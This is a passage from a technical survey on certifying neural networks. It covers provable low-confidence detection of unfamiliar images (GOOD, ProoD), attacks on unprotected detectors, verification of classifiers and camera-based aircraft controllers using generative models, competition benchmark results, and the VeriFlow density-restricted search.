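Confidence is the largest softmax probability. For class k it equals 1 divided by the sum of exp(fₗ − fₖ) over all classes l, where fₖ is the logit of class k. It therefore depends only on the differences between logits. GOOD passes intervals through the network up to the last layer, then computes an upper bound uₖₗ on each difference fₖ − fₗ. This gives

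confidence anywhere in the ball ≤ the largest, over k, of 1 / Σₗ exp(−uₖₗ).

Bounding the difference between two logits directly avoids some of the looseness of interval arithmetic. If the logits are 3h and 2h, where h is a neuron's output between 0 and 1, bounding each logit separately allows a difference of up to 3. Subtracting the last layer's weights first gives 3h − 2h = h, which is at most 1.

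Suppose a classifier has ten classes and no two logits differ by more than 1. If the softmax denominator is scaled so that the term for class k is exp(0) = 1, each of the other nine terms is at least exp(−1), or about 0.37. Confidence is therefore at most 1/(1 + 9/e), or about 0.23, compared with 0.10 when all classes are equally likely. If the logits could differ by as much as 5, the bound would rise to 0.94, so a useful guarantee requires nearly equal logits throughout the ball.

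Bitterwolf and colleagues train the network to make these bounds small. The loss has two parts: the usual classification loss on familiar images, and a penalty on unfamiliar ones. If u is the largest of the bounds uₖₗ for an unfamiliar image, the penalty is

log(u²/2 + 1).

The logarithm keeps training stable, because u can be very large at first. A bound of 1,000 gives a penalty of about 13, while a bound of 0.1 gives about 0.005. The radius and the weight of the penalty also increase gradually during training.

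The unfamiliar images came from 80 Million Tiny Images, a large collection of small pictures from the web. Some showed objects from the known classes, for which low confidence would be wrong. A variant therefore applies the worst-case penalty only to the easiest images in each batch. For the rest, it penalises confidence on the original image without considering perturbations. GOOD₈₀ applies the worst-case penalty to the easiest 80% of images, and GOOD₁₀₀ applies it to all of them.

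In one example, the classifier GOOD₈₀ received a picture of a chimpanzee. The classifier had been trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles in ten classes, none of which includes chimpanzees. For any image within 0.01 of that picture, GOOD₈₀ provably gives no class more than 22.7% confidence.

Bitterwolf and colleagues measured performance over many images with a guaranteed AUC, the chance that the confidence on a random familiar image exceeds the proved upper bound on confidence for the whole ball around a random unfamiliar one. They also attacked the unfamiliar images, which gives an upper limit on the true worst-case AUC.

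| Familiar images, radius and method | Unfamiliar images | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, 0.3, GOOD₁₀₀ | Clothing | 100.0% | 96.5% | 78.0% |
| Digits, 0.3, GOOD₁₀₀ | Letters | 99.0% | 53.8% | 3.3% |
| House numbers, 0.03, GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-10 | 99.7% | 98.4% | 98.1% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01, GOOD₈₀ | CIFAR-100 | 85.6% | 48.2% | 42.3% |
| CIFAR-10, 0.01, GOOD₁₀₀ | CIFAR-100 | 70.0% | 54.7% | 54.2% |

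CIFAR-100 contains photographs from 100 other classes. None of these test collections served as unfamiliar images in training, so the low confidence carried over to new kinds of image. For house numbers the guarantee is nearly perfect. But on CIFAR-10, GOOD₈₀ has a guaranteed AUC below the 50% that a detector assigning random scores would get under any attack. GOOD₁₀₀ has a guaranteed AUC slightly above 50%, but it performs much worse on unaltered images.

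The guarantees lower classification accuracy little or not at all compared with ordinary training of the same architecture. Accuracy was 98.7% with the guarantees and 99.4% with ordinary training on digits, 96.3% and 95.5% on house numbers, and 90.1% for both on CIFAR-10 with GOOD₈₀. By contrast, a classifier with certified robustness on the familiar CIFAR-10 images reached only 71.2% at a similar radius. The difference makes sense because a classifier's output can stay nearly constant around images it should reject, which is easy to certify, but the classifier has to distinguish between familiar images.

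### ProoD: a separate certified detector

GOOD has to bound the difference between every pair of classes, so ten classes require 100 bounds and 100 classes require 10,000. It also restricts the whole classifier to a shallow architecture, because interval bounds become too loose in deep networks. Meinke, Bitterwolf and Hein (2021) tried to train GOOD on CIFAR-100 in *Provably Adversarially Robust Detection of Out-of-Distribution Data (Almost) for Free*, but its accuracy stayed below 25%.

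Their alternative, ProoD, uses two networks. A small discriminator estimates the probability q(x) that image x is familiar, and an ordinary classifier estimates the probability c(y | x) of each label y. With K classes, the combined prediction is

p(y | x) = q(x) · c(y | x) + (1 − q(x)) / K.

If the discriminator is certain that an image is unfamiliar, every class gets probability 1/K. Since c(y | x) can never exceed 1, an upper bound q̄ on the discriminator's output in a ball also bounds the final confidence:

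confidence anywhere in the ball ≤ 1/K + q̄ · (K − 1)/K.

For ten classes and q̄ = 0.1, confidence is at most 0.1 + 0.09 = 0.19, even if an attacker fully controls the classifier's output. Only the discriminator needs a certificate, so the classifier can be any depth. The discriminator has five layers, and its training penalises the interval bound on its output in a ball of radius 0.01 around each unfamiliar image. The classifier then trains as part of the combined model while the discriminator stays fixed.

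ProoD also prevents confidence from approaching 100% far from the data. The discriminator's last hidden layer consists of ReLUs, whose outputs are never negative, and all weights from this layer to the output are negative, so larger hidden values can only lower q. As an input moves outward along a line, it eventually stays in one linear region. If at least one hidden value keeps growing in that region, q falls to 0 and the confidence falls to 1/K. This condition held in every case that Meinke and colleagues checked. Even if it fails, the negative weights put a fixed limit below 1 on q.

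The discriminator initially treats familiar and unfamiliar images as equally common, which makes its probability of "familiar" too low for most applications. Meinke and colleagues therefore add a constant Δ to its output before converting it into a probability, which multiplies the odds of "familiar" by exp(Δ). For CIFAR-10 they chose Δ = 3, a factor of about 20. The shift weakens the guarantee. If q̄ was 0.01 before the shift, it becomes about 0.17, and the bound on confidence rises from about 0.11 to 0.25.

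| Familiar images | Accuracy, ProoD | Accuracy, outlier exposure | Unfamiliar images | AUC, unaltered | AUC, attacked | Guaranteed AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% | 94.91% | CIFAR-100 | 89.8% | 46.8% | 46.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 94.99% | 94.91% | House numbers | 98.3% | 54.1% | 53.3% |
| CIFAR-100 | 77.16% | 77.25% | House numbers | 91.5% | 19.8% | 19.7% |
| Nine types of animal | 97.25% | 97.10% | Flowers | 96.9% | 58.0% | 57.5% |
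| Nine types of animal | 97.25% | 97.10% | Aircraft | 99.8% | 67.9% | 67.4% |

The "almost free" in the title holds for classification accuracy and for detection on unaltered images, but the guarantees are modest. For CIFAR-100, they ranged from 9.0% to 22.5% across the four kinds of unfamiliar image, far below the 50% that a random score would achieve.

The guaranteed AUC was never more than 1.4 percentage points below the AUC under attack, so a better verifier would barely improve the guarantee. Interval arithmetic, though loose in other settings, is nearly exact on a network trained to suit it. The weakness therefore comes more from how the networks behave than from the proofs.

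### The limits of guaranteed low confidence

These methods guarantee low confidence only in small balls around particular images. A colour image of 32 × 32 pixels has 3,072 values. A ball of radius 0.01 covers at most a fiftieth of each value's range, so it contains at most about 10⁻⁵²¹⁹ of all possible images. Most possible images are noise, so this figure exaggerates the practical gap, but another photograph of the same chimpanzee would still fall far outside the ball. The verifier would have to compute a new bound for that photograph, and the bound might be high. Good results on several test collections make it more likely that other images will also have low bounds, but do not prove it.

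The certified radius is also smaller than those in common attacks. Attacks on CIFAR images often use 8/255, or about 0.031, which is three times the radius in the main experiments. GOOD and ProoD gave some guarantees beyond their training radii, and ProoD gave some at 8/255.

Training also needs a collection of images to represent everything else the classifier might see. Meinke and colleagues used OpenImages instead of 80 Million Tiny Images because of concerns about offensive labels in the latter. With OpenImages, all the methods they tested separated CIFAR-10 from CIFAR-100 poorly. The choice of collection therefore affects the result, and no theorem guarantees that the collection resembles the unknown objects a system will be shown.

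A working detector also needs a threshold, which the AUC does not specify. Engineers commonly set it so that the detector accepts 95% of familiar images, then measure the share of unfamiliar images it also accepts. Meinke and colleagues report that neither ProoD nor any other method they considered could give a useful worst-case bound on this rate. ProoD also doesn't protect familiar images, so an attacker might still get the system to reject a valid one. Franco and colleagues judged ProoD's guarantees not yet useful in practice because most were below 50%.

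### Attacks on detectors without guarantees

Most OOD detectors come with no proof of robustness, which matters because attacks can defeat them. Azizmalayeri, Soltani Moakhar and colleagues (2022), in *Your Out-of-Distribution Detection Method is Not Robust!*, attacked earlier defences by changing both familiar and unfamiliar images by up to 8/255. Almost all the defences did worse than chance. Some of the original evaluations had used changes of only 1/255, and others had attacked the classifier instead of the detector.

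Detectors are still vulnerable to attack. *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* (Stoica, Hekal and Lomuscio, 2026) proposes a defence called ROSS, which makes 25 copies of an image with random noise added and computes a detection score for each. It uses the median score, and adds a bonus if the scores vary little and the median exceeds a level that 95% of familiar images pass. The table shows the AUC for CIFAR-10 when an attacker tries to make unfamiliar images look familiar. The fDBD detector estimates how far an image's features are from the boundaries between classes.

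| Detector | Attack of 2/255 | Attack of 4/255 | Attack of 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier's confidence | 57.8% | 25.1% | 3.8% |
| fDBD | 69.5% | 43.5% | 17.9% |
| ROSS applied to fDBD | 81.0% | 74.6% | 58.8% |

These figures may overstate ROSS's robustness. The attack took 40 steps and followed the gradient of the underlying score instead of the full ROSS score, so it was not adapted to the defence. Meinke and colleagues had already used attacks with up to 500 steps and several restarts to reduce the AUC of an ordinary classifier's confidence to below 1% at a radius of 0.01. Their attacks, which were better adapted, also defeated two published defences that had seemed robust. Stoica and colleagues provide no certificate that rules out the same outcome for ROSS.

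### Detection by counterfactual distance

Another recent detector returns to the idea that familiar images lie further from the boundaries between classes. A counterfactual for an image is a similar input that gets a different label. Stoica, Leofante and Lomuscio (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Counterfactual Distance*, find one for each of the other classes and average the distances. They measure these distances between the features in the network's second-to-last layer, to save computation. If z is the image's feature vector, c_y its counterfactual for class y, and μ the average feature vector of the training set, the score is

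(1/(K − 1)) · Σ ‖c_y − z‖ / ‖z − μ‖, summed over the K − 1 other classes.

A low score suggests an unfamiliar image. Dividing by the distance from the centre also addresses the problem that Franco and colleagues identified. Far from the data, the distance to a boundary grows in proportion to the distance from the centre, so the ratio levels off instead of growing without limit.

| Familiar images | AUC, counterfactual distance | AUC, fDBD | Unfamiliar images accepted, counterfactual distance | Unfamiliar images accepted, fDBD |
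|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 93.5% | 93.2% | 25.8% | 23.8% |
| CIFAR-100 | 97.1% | 82.0% | 13.8% | 51.4% |
| ImageNet-200 | 92.6% | 90.2% | 33.6% | 35.0% |

The last two columns use a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images. Each figure is an average over four collections of unaltered unfamiliar images. Stoica and colleagues suggest that the large gain on CIFAR-100 may come from averaging 99 distances instead of nine. The results on CIFAR-10 are uneven. When the unfamiliar images were photographs of places, the method accepted 48.6% of them, compared with 29.2% for fDBD.

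This method is closely related to verification but does not prove anything. If a verifier certifies an image at radius r, no counterfactual exists within r, so the nearest one is at least r away. Finding a counterfactual by search gives an upper limit on that distance, because a closer one may exist. Stoica and colleagues choose their counterfactuals from the training set, which takes about 9 milliseconds per image for 100 classes. An exact search could use mixed-integer programming, but that problem is NP-complete.

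### Certifying a region instead of a ball

A verifier can also work backwards from an output to its preimage, the set of inputs that produce it. This makes it possible to certify a detector over a whole input domain. Björklund, Zaitsev and colleagues (2025) demonstrate this in *Efficient Preimage Approximation for Neural Network Certification*, using a network with two inputs and an additional output for "outlier". Their tool, PREMAP2, approximates the region that the network accepts as familiar with an inner set that contains only accepted points and an outer set that contains every accepted point.

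The network is certain to accept any point inside the inner region and to reject any point outside the outer one, while points between the two remain undecided. The inner region had about 90% of the true region's area and took 6.9 seconds to compute. The outer one had about 110% and took 2.9 seconds. An earlier tool, INVPROP, could compute only the outer region.

This covers the entire square from −2 to 2 in both inputs, including points nobody sampled. But "certified outlier" means only that the network classifies the point as an outlier, so a badly trained detector could get perfect certificates for wrong decisions. The demonstration is also very small. For images, Björklund and colleagues certified changes only within patches of 3 × 3 to 6 × 6 pixels, with the rest of the image fixed.

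Guarantees about confidence are harder still for models that answer questions about images. *Vision-Language Model Confidence Is Not a Property of the Answer* (2026) considers a uniform certificate, which would show that no allowed change to any input can move the model's confidence by more than some amount γ. If the model's confidence in a correct answer exceeds its confidence in an incorrect one by more than 2γ, it would then remain higher under attack. With confidences of 0.9 and 0.6, for example, γ would have to be below 0.15. None of the confidence measures in the paper met the condition for a useful certificate. A measure that fails the condition may still work on average, because the condition is sufficient but not necessary.

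## Proving a classifier correct under a learned distribution shift

Robustness certificates cover balls too small to include a foggy version of a clear photograph, and real fog, snow or blur has no simple formula to use as a precondition. Wu, Tagomori and colleagues therefore train a second neural network to produce shifted images (*Toward Certified Robustness Against Real-World Distribution Shifts*, 2022). A verifier then checks the classifier on every image that this network can produce from a given photograph, within a stated limit.

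### Learning the set of shifted images

The second network is part of a conditional variational autoencoder (CVAE), a generative model that here learns from pairs of images. Each pair consists of a clean image and a shifted version of it. Three networks train together:

- The encoder receives both images and summarises the change in eight latent variables.
- The generator G receives the clean image and the latent variables, and tries to reproduce the shifted image.
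- The prior network receives only the clean image x. It outputs a mean μ(x) and a standard deviation σ(x) for each latent variable, which describe the values to expect for that image.

Verification needs only the generator and the prior network. For a clean image x, the set of shifted images is

S(x) = {G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x)) : ‖z‖ ≤ δ}.

Setting the latent variables z to 0 gives a typical shifted version of x, and δ limits how far z may move from 0, in standard deviations. The clean image x need not be in S(x). The goal is to prove that the classifier gives every image in S(x) the correct label of x. This assumes that the shift never changes what the image shows.

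The choice of δ determines how much of the learned shift a proof covers. In the CVAE, each coordinate of z follows a standard normal distribution. If all eight latent variables affect the image, a set with δ = 0.5 contains at most 0.05% of the images that the generator would produce at random. If only one variable matters, which is plausible for a simple shift, the same set contains 38%. To contain 95%, δ would have to be about 2 with one variable and at least 2.7 with eight. (These figures are a separate calculation.)

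Wu and colleagues join the generator to the classifier f by feeding it the generated image. Because x is fixed, μ(x) and σ(x) are constants, and the joined network f(G(x, μ(x) + zσ(x))) has only eight unknown inputs. The precondition is ‖z‖ ≤ δ, and the postcondition is that some wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. If the answer is SAT, the verifier returns a value of z, which the generator turns into an image that people can inspect.

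### Refining the sigmoids

Image generators usually end in a layer of sigmoids, ρ(v) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵛ), which keep every pixel value between 0 and 1. Fixing the phase of a ReLU makes it linear, but a sigmoid is curved, so splitting its range into finitely many pieces never makes it exactly linear. Verifiers can enclose the curve between straight lines, as they do for unstable ReLUs. Existing methods did this only once for each sigmoid and had no way to refine the bounds if they were too loose. The generators here have one sigmoid for each output value, 784 for a handwritten digit and 3,072 for a small colour photograph.

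Wu and colleagues tighten the enclosure only where a failed proof shows the need. This is an instance of counterexample-guided abstraction refinement, an established technique in software and hardware verification. It works as follows:

1. Replace each sigmoid with two straight lines, one above the curve and one below it, and keep the ReLUs exact. The simplified network allows everything the real one can do, and some things it can't.
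2. Run a verifier, in this case Marabou, on the simplified network. If the answer is UNSAT, the property also holds for the real network, and the procedure ends.
3. If the answer is SAT, compare the value that the verifier assigned to each sigmoid's output with the true value of ρ at its input. If they all match, the counterexample is real, and the procedure ends.
4. Otherwise, choose some of the sigmoids that don't match. For each one, add a bound made of two line segments that meet on the curve at the input in question. This rules out the false counterexample. Return to step 2.

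For example, suppose the input to a sigmoid lies between 0 and 4. The lower line joins the ends of the curve, (0, 0.5) and (4, 0.982). At v = 2 this line is at 0.741, while the true output is 0.881. The verifier might therefore return a counterexample in which the pixel is 0.75 at v = 2, a value no real input can produce there. The refinement adds a lower bound that runs from (0, 0.5) to (2, 0.881) and on to (4, 0.982). It excludes the false value and tightens the bound nearby. At v = 1, the gap between the lower bound and the curve shrinks from 0.11 to 0.04.

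Each new bound has a kink, and the verifier may have to check both sides of the kink separately. To reduce this extra work, the procedure adds at most 30 bounds in the first round and doubles the limit in each later round. Wu and colleagues also tried giving every sigmoid finer bounds from the start. On the smallest pair of digit networks, this lowered the average certified δ from 0.157 to 0.137.

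The procedure is sound, and each refinement provably excludes the latest false counterexample. The loop may still never end, because a new false counterexample can always appear close to the old one.

### Certified radii for digits and photographs

The first experiment used sheared (slanted) handwritten digits from the MNIST collection and CIFAR-10 photographs with added fog. For each of 100 correctly classified images, Wu and colleagues raised δ in steps of 0.02 until the verifier found a counterexample or failed to settle the query within 20 minutes. The table shows the largest δ that each method could certify, averaged over the images.

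| Images and shift | Networks | Straight-line bounds only | With branching | With branching and refinement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits, shear | Smallest pair | 0.104 | 0.139 | 0.157 |
| Digits, shear | Largest pair | 0.082 | 0.116 | 0.122 |
| Photographs, fog | Smallest pair | 0.219 | 0.273 | 0.287 |
| Photographs, fog | Largest pair | 0.120 | 0.154 | 0.172 |

The smallest generator-classifier pair for digits had 200 and 64 ReLUs, respectively, and the largest had 400 and 192. The photograph classifiers had two convolutional layers with three filters each, far fewer than in ordinary image classifiers.

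Across all ten pairs of networks, refinement raised the certified δ by 5–13% compared with branching alone. The average gain was always less than one search step, and the proofs took longer. Refinement helped more in a separate test of local robustness on classifiers with sigmoids throughout, where it increased the number of certified images from 57 to 96 on a nine-layer network.

The radii are also small relative to the shift. Even if only one latent variable matters, the best average radius, 0.287, covers about 23% of the images the generator would produce at random.

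A second experiment fixed δ and counted how many of 100 correctly classified images the verifier could certify within 20 minutes.

| Images | Shift | δ = 0.1 | δ = 0.2 | δ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Digits | Brightness | 99 | 96 | 89 |
| Digits | Contrast | 90 | 85 | 74 |
| Digits | Blur | 86 | 79 | 65 |
| Digits | Scale | 95 | 84 | 3 |
| Digits | Rotation | 51 | 11 | 1 |
| Digits | Shear | 76 | 4 | 0 |
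| Photographs | Blur | 100 | 99 | 94 |
| Photographs | Brightness | 97 | 96 | 86 |
| Photographs | Contrast | 97 | 95 | 77 |
| Photographs | Fog | 84 | 64 | 11 |

An image may be missing from these counts because it has a real counterexample or because the verifier ran out of time. The counts also can't be used to rank the shifts by difficulty, because Wu and colleagues trained a separate generator for each shift, and the same δ can correspond to a large change in one and a small change in another.

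Although the paper's title refers to real-world shifts, a program generated all of these shifts by altering images, for instance by rotating a digit by a random angle of up to 60 degrees in either direction. The pairs were therefore free to produce, but the shifts in the experiments did have formulas. Pairs for real fog would require photographing the same scene in clear and foggy weather. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that this may be expensive but think that safety-critical uses could justify the cost.

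They also compared four ways of training a digit classifier, using the shear shift and 500 correctly classified images for each classifier.

| Training method | Accuracy, original test images | Accuracy, generated sheared images | Certified, δ = 0.05 | Certified, δ = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 97.9% | 71.6% | 73.2% | 62.4% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 97.8% | 78.7% | 91.4% | 37.0% |
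| Adversarial | 97.0% | 79.5% | 91.0% | 73.8% |
| With shifted images from a generative model | 97.2% | 96.5% | 97.2% | 86.6% |

Invariant risk minimisation looks for features that predict equally well in several training environments. It gave nearly the same accuracy on sheared images as adversarial training, but at δ = 0.1 the verifier certified half as many images for invariant risk minimisation as for adversarial training. Accuracy on sampled images was therefore a poor predictor of how many sets the verifier could certify in full.

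The best classifier was trained on images with the same shift it was later evaluated on, so sheared digits were not out of distribution for it. Training this way is good engineering if the designers know which shift to expect, but the result doesn't show how the classifier would perform under a shift they hadn't anticipated.

### The competition benchmark

The Marabou team, which includes Wu, turned the sheared digits into a benchmark of 72 queries, each about a different S(x), for the annual verifier competition. *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* (Brix, Bak and colleagues, 2023) lists five of that year's seven tools as entrants on this benchmark.

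The benchmark was still in use in 2026, with an average time limit of five minutes per query. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) that six tools solved all 72 queries, proving 64 and finding counterexamples for the other eight.

| Tool | Proved | Counterexample found | Total solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN, CORA, n2v, NeuralSAT, PyRAT, Vibecheck (each) | 64 | 8 | 72 |
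| ACT | 64 | 1 | 65 |
| SuperSimple | 53 | 8 | 61 |
| NNV | 49 | 8 | 57 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 8 | 8 |

A further tool, Agate, solved none, and the organisers penalised ACT for its answers on the seven remaining queries.

SuperSimple is a deliberately basic tool that searches for counterexamples with gradients, then computes bounds without branching. It solved 85% of the queries, so most no longer need an advanced verifier. The best tools all have perfect scores, so the benchmark can't show how well they would do on harder queries. A more informative test would raise δ until they failed, as the 2022 experiments did.

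### Steering an aircraft by camera

A generator can also model what a camera would see from each position of a vehicle. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) applies this to a small aircraft taxiing along a runway at 5 metres per second. (This is Sydney Katz, not Guy Katz, who led the work on Reluplex.) The system shrinks images from a wing camera to 8 × 16 grey pixels. The controller uses these 128 values to estimate the aircraft's distance p from the centreline and its heading error θ, then sets the steering angle to −0.74p − 0.44θ.

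The set of images that look like a runway is hard to specify in pixels, but the range of possible positions is easy to state. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore trained a generator to map p, θ and two latent variables to an image. The latent variables represent differences between images taken at the same p and θ, such as whether a dash of the centreline is in view. They trained the generator on 10,000 flight-simulator images of one 200-metre stretch of runway.

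This generator was part of a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish generated images from real ones while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real. Katz, Corso and colleagues then trained a smaller network made of ReLUs to imitate the generator, which avoids the difficulty with curved activation functions. The smaller network and the controller together form a network with four inputs instead of 128.

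Unlike in the Cartpole queries, two short equations describe the motion here, so the proof can cover a whole run:

1. Divide the range of p and θ into 128 × 128 cells.
2. For each cell, use a verifier to bound the steering angle over every position and heading in the cell and every value of the latent variables.
3. Use the equations of motion to find every cell that the aircraft could reach next.
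4. Repeat until the set of reachable cells stops changing.

If the aircraft starts anywhere on the runway with a heading error below 10 degrees, it provably reaches a region near the centreline within 16 seconds and stays there. The latent variables may change at every step, so the proof covers every sequence of images that the generator can produce. The analysis could not rule out that the aircraft leaves the runway from some starting positions near the edge when it is pointing outwards.

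The method overestimates where the aircraft can go, partly because it rounds the reachable set up to whole cells at each step. In *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, Cai, Fan and Bak (2024) reduced this error by analysing two steps at once and tracking how the steering depends on the position. This shrank the final reachable set from 661 cells to 240.

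They also verified an emergency braking system in which a generator draws a stopped car at a given distance. With a transformer as the controller, they proved 5,707 of 10,000 combinations of distance and speed safe. Simulations showed that 3,517 were unsafe, and the rest were undecided. Each of the four latent variables could vary only between −0.01 and 0.01. According to the paper, wider ranges would require more scalable methods.

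The taxiing network also appears in the 2026 competition, with 60 queries about whether its output stays close to a simpler linear model. Nine tools answered all 60 correctly, though one of them, SobolBox, relies on sampling, so its UNSAT answers are not proofs.

### What the generator leaves out

These proofs cover only images the generator can produce, which may not include a given real image. Wu and colleagues accept that the guarantee depends on the quality of the generator, but they argue that a failed proof comes with a counterexample people can inspect to see which network is at fault. The classifier is at fault if it labels a legible slanted 4 as a 9, whereas an unreadable smudge means the generator is at fault and may need more training data for such inputs.

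The taxiing study gives some support to this reply. In their first verification results, Katz, Corso and colleagues found that the generator often produced faulty images near the edges of its latent range. They cut the range of both latent variables from ±1 to ±0.8, which removed 36% of the latent space from the proof. An engineer who did this repeatedly could end up with a proof that holds only because the difficult images are gone. Katz, Corso and colleagues therefore checked that the smaller range still matched the training images about as well as before.

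An UNSAT answer provides no picture to inspect, and 64 of the 72 competition queries were UNSAT. A generator that leaves out part of the real variation makes UNSAT more likely. At the extreme, a generator that ignored z would produce a single image for each x, and the proof would cover only that image. Katz, Corso and colleagues encountered a milder form of this problem when one of their trial generators drew only views between the dashes of the centreline. A proof based on that generator would not have covered any view of a dash.

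Wu and colleagues cite a result by Wong and Kolter that addresses such omissions. If the CVAE has trained well enough, then with high probability a real shifted image lies within a distance β of an image generated from a latent code of size at most α. A proof for the real image would therefore need δ to be at least α and would have to cover a ball of radius β around each generated image. The queries in the experiments do not include this ball. Wu and colleagues also warn that the result's conditions may not hold in practice, and propose that people check the learned shifts.

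Katz, Corso and colleagues had already measured this kind of gap in 2021. For each training image, they used a verifier to find the closest image that the generator could produce for the same position and heading. The distances were small for the generator they chose and larger for the one that missed the dashes. If every real image were within distance r of a generated one, a proof that included balls of radius r around the generated images would cover the real images too. The researchers left combining the generator with pixel noise to future work. Their measurement also used only training images, so it could not detect conditions missing from those images, such as rain or dusk.

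Later work still uses generators without proving that they match reality. Cai and colleagues state that safety with the generator does not guarantee safety in the real world, and concentrate on making the bounds tighter. A benchmark in the 2026 competition does check one aspect of a generator. When the generator draws a car at a requested distance, a second network should estimate about the same distance. According to Ladner and colleagues, the two best tools on this benchmark proved eight of the 21 queries and found counterexamples for 12. The second network is the discriminator from the generator's training, so the two may share errors. A counterexample also doesn't show which network is wrong, and the check can't detect missing images, such as those of a type of car that the generator never draws.

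## Keeping the search to plausible inputs: VeriFlow

A generator that models one type of shift, such as fog, keeps meaningless images out of the search, but someone has to choose the shift in advance. VeriFlow restricts the search more generally, to inputs that are probable under a model of the training data. This is meant to avoid the noise images that an unrestricted search tends to return, since nobody knows whether a classifier's errors on them matter.

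### Which counterexamples are real errors?

Even counterexamples close to a known image are sometimes not errors. Afzal, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, used the verifier α,β-CROWN to find small changes to digits and CIFAR-10 photographs that alter a network's label. They call one of these a false positive because the label changed from 0 to 6 and the altered digit also looked like a 6.

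Checking thousands of images by hand was impractical, so Afzal and colleagues used other classifiers, nine for digits and 13 for photographs, in place of an expert. They accepted any label that about 30% of these classifiers chose. A counterexample was a false positive if the tested network's label was accepted. They then checked the results by hand for one digit network and one photograph network.

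| | Digits | Photographs |
|---|---|---|
| Counterexamples | 695 | 615 |
| False positives according to the classifiers | 48 (6.9%) | 12 (2.0%) |
| False positives according to the hand check | 79 (11.4%) | 35 (5.7%) |
| False positives that the classifiers missed | 44 | 27 |

The paper gives 12.86% for the hand check on digits, but its counts work out to 11.4%. The classifiers missed more than half of the false positives that people found. They also can't identify noise, because the procedure always assigns at least one label to an image.

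Afzal and colleagues reduced the digit network's false positives to 3.2% by changing the postcondition to allow any label that the classifiers accepted for the original image. VeriFlow instead changes the precondition to exclude implausible images from the verifier's search.

### Flow models and density level sets

VeriFlow is a flow model, an invertible neural network F that turns a latent point z into an input x = F(z). If we draw z at random from a simple base distribution, x approximately follows the distribution of the training data. Running F backwards recovers z from x, which gives the density of any input:

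p(x) = p_B(F⁻¹(x)) · |det J(x)|.

Here p_B is the density of the base distribution and J is the Jacobian, the matrix of derivatives of F⁻¹. Its determinant is the factor by which F⁻¹ changes volumes near x. Density is probability per unit of volume, so it falls wherever F stretches the space.

The upper density level set UDL(q) contains all inputs whose density exceeds some threshold, chosen so that the set has probability q. UDL(0.9), for example, leaves out the least dense 10% of the distribution. In pixel space this set has a complicated shape that nobody could write down as a precondition. Abu Zaid and colleagues made it simple in latent space through three design choices:

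- The Jacobian determinant is constant, so F changes all volumes by the same factor and preserves the order of densities. Without this, the order can reverse. If two latent points have densities 0.5 and 0.18, and F stretches the space tenfold around the first only, their images have densities 0.05 and 0.18.
- F is piecewise affine, so verifiers for ReLU networks can process it. Its main component splits the input into two parts, a and b, and outputs a and b + m(a), where m is a ReLU network. Subtracting m(a) inverts the step. Because b only slides, volumes stay the same.
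- The base is a Laplace distribution, whose density is proportional to exp(−‖z‖₁), where ‖z‖₁ = |z₁| + … + |z_d|. The densest latent points are therefore those with the smallest ‖z‖₁.

Together, these choices make UDL(q) the image under F of an L1 ball, the set of z with ‖z‖₁ ≤ r. Linear constraints can describe this ball exactly, but not the round ball that the more common Gaussian base would give. As with the shift generators, the engineer joins F to the classifier, and the verifier searches over z.

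The radius r depends only on q and the number of latent variables. With two variables the ball is a diamond. |z₁| and |z₂| each follow an exponential distribution, so their sum s has density s·e⁻ˢ. Integrating from 0 to r gives

1 − e⁻ʳ(1 + r) = q.

| q | Radius r | Area of the diamond, 2r² | Density at the edge, relative to the centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.68 | 5.6 | 19% |
| 90% | 3.89 | 30 | 2.0% |
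| 99% | 6.64 | 88 | 0.13% |
| 99.9% | 9.23 | 170 | 0.01% |

Raising q admits rarer inputs, so an engineer can widen a check gradually. The verifier tries to prove the property on UDL(0.5), then on UDL(0.9) and UDL(0.99), until it finds a counterexample. It can also search only the band between two diamonds, such as 3.89 < ‖z‖₁ ≤ 6.64. Going from 90% to 99% adds only nine percentage points of probability but nearly triples the diamond's area. Because F scales all volumes equally, the set of inputs also nearly triples in volume.

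### Results with and without the flow

In the 2024 version, Abu Zaid and colleagues shrank handwritten digits to 10 × 10 pixels and trained one flow per digit. They checked whether the classifier was always confident when it labelled an image 7, and did the same for 8. When the verifier could use any greyscale image, both counterexamples were noise. When it searched only UDL(0.01), the densest 1%, the counterexamples looked like a 7 and an 8. An engineer can learn more from recognisable digits than from noise, but these few images don't show how often the method succeeds.

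A second experiment was meant to cover the tail of the distribution, between the 90% and 99% sets, where the classifier was supposed to have low confidence. The flow again produced recognisable but unusual digits, which the classifier labelled with high confidence. The paper describes the searched set inconsistently, as both the tail and the densest 1%. The low-confidence requirement is also debatable, because high confidence that an oddly written 0 is a 0 may be justified, just as it may be for a car in snow.

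The 2026 AAAI conference version applies the flow to robustness. The verifier must show that no image in UDL(q) gets a different label when each pixel changes by up to ε. One such proof would replace separate local proofs for a fraction q of the data. (Abu Zaid and colleagues write 1 − q in the paper but give the correct fraction, q, on their conference poster.) For the digit 0 and ε = 0.001, Marabou completed the proof in 3.7 seconds, about as long as 170 local proofs take with the same verifier.

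This proof covered only a small box containing less than 1% of the intended level set. Abu Zaid and colleagues report that they used the box because the verifier behaved erratically when they combined several networks. The comparison therefore doesn't show how long a proof over a full level set would take. The images for the local proofs came from the same box instead of the test set. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the radius is only a quarter of one brightness step in an 8-bit image.

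### Extreme points in the most probable set

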